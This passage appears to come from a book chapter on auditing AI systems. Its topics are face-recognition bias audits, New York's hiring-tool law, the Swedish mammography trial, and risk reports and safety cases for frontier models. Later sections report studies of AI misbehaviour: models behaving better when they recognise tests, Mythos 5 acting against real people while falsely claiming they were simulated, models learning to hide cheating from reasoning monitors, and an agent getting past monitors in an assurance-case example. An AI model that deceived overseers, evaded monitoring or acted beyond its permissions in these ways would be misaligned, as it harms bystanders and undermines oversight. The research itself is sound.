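The audit probably caused much of this improvement, since IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how their programs performed in 2017. The companies may also have tuned their programs to this test. They did not have the photographs, but the original article contained enough information to rebuild the collection.

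IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, while they counted the program's best guess for every face it detected. A customer who uses every answer will get an error rate closer to the higher figure. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance how to treat uncertain answers, because otherwise they and the company can report very different error rates that are both correct.

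An audit of one task also tends to lead to fixes for that task only. In 2019 the standards institute NIST measured how often 189 face-recognition algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people. Depending on the algorithm, these false matches were 10 to 100 times as common with Asian and African American faces as with white ones. Better results at guessing someone's sex, which is a different task, had not shown that the industry's other products were sound.

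### What an auditor is allowed to see

Raji and Buolamwini needed only to submit photographs and count mistakes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for many other questions. They distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Error rates on those inputs, and that a particular failure exists |
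| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | All the weights, and the ability to retrain the model | Worst-case behaviour, hidden abilities and some causes of failure |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, design documents and the developer's own test results | Whether a fault began in the data or a design choice, and what the developer did about it |

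Their main argument is that queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random queries will reveal at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An auditor who sends 10,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 queries. An auditor with access to the weights can search much faster. The calculation that adjusts the weights during training can instead be used to adjust the input in whatever direction makes a mistake more likely. Access to the weights also lets an auditor retrain a language model on a few harmful examples, which can bring back abilities that the developer had tried to suppress.

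Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to produce better explanations, but this part of their case is less convincing. Some saliency methods use a network's internals and still produce nearly the same picture when the weights are random. The paper also suggests that an auditor could use a classifier to check whether a model's internal values contain information about a user's politics. If the classifier finds none, the model is less likely to be flattering the user's political views, but the classifier may have been too weak to find it.

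*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them evidence about the actual system and works for any kind of model. This position is compatible with the previous one. Development records may describe a system that no longer matches the one in use, and querying the system would reveal the difference. But queries alone would not have exposed the unfairness of the patient-selection software, which researchers found only by consulting medical records.

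Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets. Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other fields. An auditor could write tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could require confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers, who may well take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

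These safeguards deal with leaks, but they don't address a company's possible fear of what an honest auditor would publish. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of the most capable models had used only queries and limited documents. Some evaluators have since had more access, including METR in its 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about risk.

### New York's law on hiring tools

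In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results, and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

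$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without violating that law. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

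For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They were looking for what a determined applicant could find:

| | Employers | Published audits | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The figures therefore do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Two companies can use the same software, and only one may need an audit because the other gives slightly more weight to interviews than to the score. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the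 score.

An employer without a published audit may therefore use no such tool, or use one in a way the law does not cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding an audit, or the students may have failed to find its audit. If 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used tools covered by the law, the 14 audits would mean that 70% of them had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

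Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law. This would reduce the number of audits without any employer breaking the law.

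The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The law gives employers most of the control over whether results are published, and those who withheld them may have had sound legal advice. The city can fine them at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant win a much more expensive discrimination suit.

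By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. A year later, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. When the staff made test calls to report problems with hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place, so the small number of complaints to the city was poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

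The comptroller's review is better evidence of violations than the count of websites, because staff examined particular companies and compared their findings with the city's. But the review ran into the same obstacle. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool would remove much of the ambiguity, since failing to declare would itself be a violation.

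The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its enforcement agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement overall. A 2026 local law requires a study of how these tools affect employees, effects the audits were not designed to measure.

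### Who pays the auditor

In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again the next year.

The best evidence on how much it matters who hires and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a 2013 article, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported that auditors working under the usual arrangement found 7% of plants above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants cut their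 pollution. Nobody has run a similar experiment with AI auditors. Their work leaves more room for judgement than measuring emissions does, so the pressure to please a client could easily have a larger effect.

Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest. To address it, American law requires the auditors of listed companies to register with a public board, follow common standards and avoid certain ties to their clients. AI auditors have few agreed standards and no established system of training or certification.

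Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, try to supply some of this evidence. They use "assurance" for an examination that covers how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as what the system does, and that ideally begins before coding starts. The outside examiner interviews people ranging from executives to those the system affects, and collects the data, code and test results. A grid describes four levels of practice for each stage of the work, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system also gets one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means that the examiner did not have enough access to judge it. This rule is sensible because a company cannot get a clean report by withholding its records.

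The researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that executives had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed these problems, but an interview at the start might have saved the company the cost of building the tool.

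The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. One future user wanted to know how the model would affect people looking for housing but could find no concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and people struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

These trials tested only half of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents from either organisation, so they could assess only what people said about the systems. That would seem to deserve the lowest grade on their own scale. They also did not interview any of the people who needed housing, and a staff member doubted that those people would understand the questions.

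Six experts in auditing and governance found the method clear and fairly complete, though one thought it too general and another thought it a poor fit for general-purpose AI. They were more doubtful that anyone would use it. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside examination. Kim and colleagues agree that companies currently have little incentive to do so. A research centre sponsored by PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms, partly funded their study. PwC would have an obvious interest in a new market for assurance. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it shows how hard it is to find a funder with no stake in the outcome.

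### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Audits examine a system or the organisation behind it. Even if nobody understands the model, a clinical trial can measure what happens to people when doctors use the system. The best example is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a neural network called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. If the software sends one examination in ten to two readers, 100 examinations take 110 readings instead of 200. In the trial, the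 AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

The researchers first checked that this was safe. Their interim analysis covered 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

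The difference in cancers found could have been due to chance, and the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. With all the women included, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. This 29% rise, about one extra cancer for every 700 women, is unlikely to be due to chance.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If the software helps radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer of these. The final analysis, published in early 2026, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18%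 more. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and it did, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran the software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. They estimated that it might have helped radiologists find about a fifth of these cancers earlier. One of the researchers worked for the software's maker. The trial's result is compatible with both that estimate and no effect, which is a good reason not to treat a study of old images as a forecast.

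The trial also reported a significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Sensitivity works out at 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%, with AI and about 74% without. But the formula counts harmless cancers as successes, so if the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had all been harmless and the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, though some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

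Even with these doubts, a Swedish screening programme has good reason to use this software in this way, because it can expect to find at least as many cancers with a little over half as many readings and without more false alarms. Nobody had to explain how the network works to establish this. American hospitals had no comparable evidence when they adopted computer-aided detection, and later studies found no benefit from it.

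The trial provides less evidence for hospitals elsewhere. Swedish radiologists called back about 2% of women, whereas the American radiologists in Fenton's study called back 10% even before they had the software. Where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, there is no second reading for AI to eliminate, and its effect on the first could be different. The trial also used only one company's product with one type of mammography machine. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast-imaging specialists, notes that there are still few studies of AI with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image.

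*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's national screening programme found about 18% more cancers when they used AI. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with it may have differed from those screened without it in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. The software was also a different product from the one studied elsewhere. The agreement between the studies makes it more likely that AI can help in screening generally, but it does not show that any particular program will.

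A manufacturer can also release a new version of its software while a trial is running. The new version may behave differently, and repeating a trial of 106,000 women for every update would be impractical. A screening programme can compare the old and new versions on stored mammograms, then track callbacks and interval cancers after the change. But interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and by then the manufacturer may have released another version.

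## Evidence about the most capable models, 2023 to 2026

Hoeffding's margin of error assumes that test cases are drawn at random from the population of cases the model will be used on. Nobody can define that population for a general-purpose language model, because customers use it for tasks as different as writing software, summarising contracts and explaining a chest pain. The people who run a breast-screening programme, by contrast, know what their software has to do and roughly which women will attend.

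Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one in 1,000 programming tasks and one in 50 medical questions. On a test that is nine-tenths programming and one-tenth medicine, it fails 0.29% of the time, but a clinic that asks it only medical questions will see it fail 2% of the time. The developer could publish both figures, but it can't publish one for every use, because customers keep finding new uses and many now let models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

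The limits of such a model's abilities are also hard to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR had too few harder tasks ready to set a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run frontier research projects lasting several weeks entirely by itself, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

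### System cards and risk reports

The main public record of such a model is its system card, which covers what a model card does and also the safeguards and attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous abilities. A team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found it ineffective at both. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the team did not have access to the final version.

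Publishing a card was voluntary, and developers sometimes did it late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

A system card describes one model at its release to customers, but developers often use their strongest models internally before then. A risk report can cover those models too, and it gives a reasoned conclusion about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one for Anthropic as practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe because they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued ends their developer did not intend. Early in 2026 METR tried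 writing a risk report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 raises its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. It also contains admissions more damaging to the company than anything in most model cards. Those listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that unmonitored agents had once had access to sensitive resources.

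### What developers must publish

Since 2025, the law has required some of this disclosure. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

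| | Developers covered | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | A plan for managing catastrophic risks; with each new model, a summary of the risk assessment and of outsiders' part in it | Summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of models; reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
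| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies | A similar plan and similar reports | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code, published in July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk | The full plan, and a report on each model |

California lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

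Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan, but the company decides what the plan promises. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group, that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Both may be right, since a company can want a stricter law for everyone and still avoid liability for promises its competitors have not made.

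### Building an assurance case

A long report full of test results can leave readers guessing which of them the conclusion depends on. An assurance case makes the connection explicit. Suppose a bank lets a language model work on its software unsupervised, and wants to show that customer data is safe from it:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts by the agent to send customer data out of the bank would succeed |
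| Argument | The data can leave only if the agent gets through the network barrier and a monitoring program fails to stop it |
| Evidence | Testers tried 300 times to get through the barrier and always failed. The monitor stopped 190 of 200 staged attempts |
| Assumptions | The staged attempts resemble real ones. The barrier and the monitor fail independently. Nobody changes the settings |
| What would defeat it | The agent finds a method the testers did not try. The attempts that get through the barrier are also the ones the monitor misses. An engineer connects the agent to email |

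If the barrier failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 tests without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tests therefore support a failure rate below 1%. The monitor missed 5% of the staged attempts. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or one success in 2,000 attempts, which is within the claim. But the multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. An agent clever enough to get through the barrier may also be clever enough to disguise what it is doing. If the monitor misses every attempt that gets through, the rate could be as high as one in 100, ten times the limit.

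A critic can challenge that assumption without repeating any of the tests, which is the best argument for safety cases. The bank also knows in advance that it must reconsider if someone connects the agent to email. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

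In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to rely on the first argument initially and to need the others as models improved.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure as the bank's case, with eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment pervading the models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four subsidiary claims support it, two of them worded only as "somewhat unlikely". Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section also lists possibilities that could undermine the argument, such as models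 recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which can help find gaps in the argument but is poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

The usual objection to safety cases is that whoever writes one has already decided on the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The row for defeaters in the bank's table partly does this, but the bank fills it in, and a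 company with a product to sell needs an outsider to look for the defeaters it would prefer not to find.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and that it agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release.

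The review of the August report had a similar result. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

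In Clymer's terms, this is an argument from inability, and it weakens as models become more capable. It is also hard to keep up to date, since METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks in June. If limited capabilities stop being a sufficient reason for confidence, Anthropic will have to rely on the parts of its case that the reviewers found least convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that even a careful reader of the public report alone would have overestimated it.

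The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, though METR made small changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), six METR staff began working in October with nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

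METR's improved access has not extended to everyone else. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The published figures in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) leave considerable room for judgement. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. One analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

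Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

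Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than the ones companies give for not naming their data sources, because a faster race could increase the risk. The redactions still leave the public depending on METR's judgement, which METR regretted.

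Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks reviews of this kind may be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate the major questions as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and notice if a company had hired a friendly evaluator. But an assurance case can be made before the science is settled. The bank's case shows that a measurement is missing, namely how often the monitor catches an agent that has already got through the barrier, and someone could make that measurement.

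### Models that recognise tests

A pneumonia network cannot tell whether an X-ray comes from a test set or a patient in the next room. A language model sometimes can tell, and may behave differently as a result. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises and $u$ the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not recognise one. If it always behaves well when it does, the rate of misbehaviour that testers see is

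$$r = (1-q)\,u$$

Two hypothetical models show the difficulty:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in tests | 24% | 6% |
| Recognises the test | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaves when it does not recognise the test | 30% | 30% |

The newer model seems four times safer but would be no safer in real use. Testers could correct for this if they knew $q$, but they can usually only estimate it from what the model writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

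The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran into this problem in October 2026. During one of its cybersecurity tests that July, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected with the test, though AISI reports that no harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers replayed the situation in simulation with several models. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 behaved much better than its predecessors. After reading its reasoning, the researchers thought part of the improvement might come from its noticing more often that someone could be testing its alignment. They also found more of this awareness in Anthropic's newer models across a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often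 for them to trust the results.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the two analyses disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains the newer models' conduct. The explanations are compatible, and the table shows why the test results alone cannot determine how much each contributes.

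Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating, wrongly, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for such conclusions. In one case, Mythos 5 inferred that a software project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every such reason they found supported the conclusion that the person was not real, which would allow the model to carry on.

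The researchers then added statements to the model's notes that the person was real and had no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every run they observed, even though it usually answered, when they asked it separately, that doing so would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment often acted against their own answers. A model's answer about what would be wrong is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

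Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated. This seems right, given that a model has been wrong about that in one case. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring, since a model that behaves well because it recognises the test may not do so elsewhere.

### Tracing a language model's computations

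If tests of a model's behaviour are unreliable, researchers can examine what happens inside it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that developers should be able to do this before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that developers do not set a language model's abilities one by one, so they cannot rule out deception or dangerous knowledge just by knowing how they trained it. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and set 2027 as Anthropic's target. He also mentioned that the legal duty to explain mortgage decisions can prevent lenders from using opaque models.

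A month earlier Anthropic's researchers had published a method for tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. It takes four steps:

1. They train a second network to re-describe the activity inside the model as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt and record which features become active.
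3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph.
4. They change some of the features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a saliency map because it shows that the answer depended on an intermediate step, much like one of MYCIN's named conclusions.

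The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take hours to analyse. The second network only approximates the original model, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to it. However, researchers can test its explanations by changing the original model, a check that most post-hoc explanations lack. Explaining how a model identified one capital city also falls far short of showing that it has no dangerous aims.

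Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea more directly by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams combined interpretability tools with searches of the data and ordinary questioning, so the result supports wider access for auditors more than any one tool.

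Researchers have also studied test recognition by altering a model's internal workings. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes how they suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The increase gives a rough idea of how much ordinary tests understated its misbehaviour, provided that the researchers had found the right patterns and that suppressing them did not impair the model in other ways.

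### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but people can trust this reasoning only partly, so it doesn't remove the need for tools that examine a model's internals. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it added 36 and 59. They found that one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

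In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The shoppers who chose stockings by position explained their choices no better, but a model's explanation matters more when people rely on it to prevent a disaster.

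Even incomplete reasoning can reveal a model's misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to use reasoning as evidence therefore have to avoid training models to make it look good. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to quite a lot of this kind of training pressure.

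The incident at AISI showed another weakness of monitoring. In the replays in which models went ahead, their reasoning considered possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did justify its actions, it falsely claimed that the target was simulated, which could also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, note that for this reason the company's own monitoring after the fact would probably not have flagged the behaviour. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

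### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Even sound internal evidence is useful only if the auditor uses it properly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI, giving it different packages of evidence for each passage. Some packages contained only quotations and notes about the passage. Others contained readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage, such as which features were active. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped these readings for ones from a different passage.

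| Evidence supplied | Citations of evidence per report |
|---|---|
| Quotations and notes only | 3.9 |
| Internal readings from the right passage | 10.1 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 9.7 |

The model cited irrelevant readings almost as often as relevant ones. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. Of the 60 reports written with the wrong readings, 39 scored at least 4 on both, so they were largely right about the passage but badly misused the evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

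The reports could be right without the readings because the model could read the passage itself. An audit of a model's hidden aims may have no such passage, and an auditor who cited irrelevant readings could easily be wrong. Yoo used a small model as the auditor, and people or stronger models might have noticed the swap. But the doctors who saw a biased model highlight irrelevant features also failed to correct for the bias. Companies that use AI to review internal evidence could run the same check by occasionally substituting readings from another case and counting how often the reviewer objects.

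Yoo also found that reports were slightly more useful (4.92 against 4.68) and about as correct when the right internal readings were added to quotations and notes. Misuse of evidence, however, rose from 1.00 to 2.13.

### Government testing before release

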